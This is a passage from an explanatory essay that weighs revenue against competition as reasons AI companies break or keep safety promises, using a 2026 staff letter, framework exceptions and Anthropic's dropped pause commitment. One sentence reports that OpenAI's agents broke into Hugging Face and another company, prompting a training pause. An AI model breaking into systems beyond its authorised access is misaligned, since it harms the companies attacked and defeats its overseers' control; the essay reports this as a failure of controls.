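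The July 2026 letter about slowing AI development, *Pacing the Frontier*, was much larger, with 1,134 signatures at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Some company leaders supported it. Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown, but asked nothing of their employers. One signatory, John Schulman, added that he would like companies to start designing such tools voluntarily before the government got involved.

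A letter that executives are happy to sign is weak evidence that staff can force a company to keep an expensive promise, and better evidence that people at every level feel trapped by competition. Staff may also lose bargaining power as AI takes over more of their work. Anthropic said in June that Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code.

### Does competition explain more than revenue?

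Competition is the strongest alternative to the revenue explanation, because it can lead a company to break a promise however the company earns its money. The frameworks contain good evidence of this. Anthropic widened its exception for cases where rivals act recklessly in October 2024, OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, and Google followed that September by allowing its release decisions to take into account how much risk a model adds compared with what competitors offer. The three companies have different revenue models, so revenue can't explain why they all ended up with much the same exception.

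Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this a prisoner's dilemma, the kind of choice the two companies face in the worked example about pausing. Changing who pays the companies wouldn't solve it.

But companies facing the same competition have behaved differently. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms while OpenAI accepted similar ones. The same article reports that OpenAI paused some of its training after its agents broke into Hugging Face and another company in July 2026, even though nobody else had agreed to stop. Competition didn't prevent that pause, although OpenAI also had selfish reasons for it, since the break-in was an alarming failure of its own controls.

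Competition can also strengthen promises. OpenAI's offer of zero data retention gave Anthropic a reason both to protect its customers' privacy and to weaken its monitoring for attacks on outsiders. Which promise is strengthened depends on what paying customers care about, so the revenue model helps explain the outcome in a way that competition alone doesn't.

### Did Anthropic keep only the promises it could afford?

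*Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* gives the bluntest version of the revenue explanation. It is an essay by an engineer who had recommended the company by name and felt let down when it dropped the promise to pause. When a commitment "turns into a disadvantage on a vertical growth curve", the engineer writes, "The commitment loses." On this view, it makes no difference how sincere the people behind the promise are or which company they work for.

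The engineer's evidence is that Anthropic made the promise when it was worth around $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion in September 2025, and dropped it at $380 billion in February 2026. The essay explicitly doesn't claim that the higher valuation caused the change, or that Anthropic's warnings are only marketing.

The dates are weaker evidence than they look. The promise survived while Anthropic's value rose about 45-fold and disappeared only after it had roughly doubled again, so if growth ended the promise, it did so slowly. It's also unclear what "afford" means here. Anthropic raised $30 billion twelve days before it dropped the promise, so it had more money to pay for a pause than ever before. But it couldn't easily accept falling behind, and that is an argument about competition as much as revenue.

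Critics of the revenue explanation can point to expensive promises that Anthropic kept. It refused to give up its last two restrictions on military use when the government threatened its business, turned away Chinese-controlled customers worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and continued to withhold Mythos Preview after OpenAI began selling a comparable model. A defender of the explanation could answer that Anthropic could evidently afford to keep these promises, but that argument is circular because it treats the fact that Anthropic kept them as proof that it could afford to.

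The moderate version of the revenue explanation fits these cases better. It claims only that expensive promises are less likely to last, which allows for a few exceptions. But all three exceptions come from Anthropic. Revenue alone doesn't explain this well, which suggests that the people in charge make some difference.

### What do the famous cases leave out?

Both sides of this argument rely on promises that made the news, and those aren't a fair sample. Suppose AI companies have made 100 promises, of which 20 are expensive to keep and 80 are cheap. They break half of the expensive ones and a tenth of the cheap ones, which makes 18 broken promises. Reporters cover the ten expensive promises that companies broke and five of the ten they kept, but none of the cheap ones. A reader of the news would conclude that companies break two thirds of their promises, when the true figure is 18%.

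The news also can't show whether cost affects which promises companies keep. The coverage would look the same if companies broke half of their cheap promises too. To find out, someone has to look up all the dull promises that cost almost nothing and check whether companies kept them.

Stories about companies making sacrifices have the same problem. Companies have good reason to publicise their sacrifices, and the public learned from Amodei himself how long Anthropic had held back its Mythos-level model. Other sacrifices may never become public, because sales teams don't usually announce that they have turned down a customer. The famous cases could therefore make companies look either better or worse than they are.

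The studies by Zhu and by Wang and colleagues avoid much of this problem because they include ordinary promises as well as famous ones. But neither records what each promise cost or who was paying the company at the time. Until someone adds that information, the case for the revenue explanation will depend heavily on a few dozen well-known decisions at five companies.
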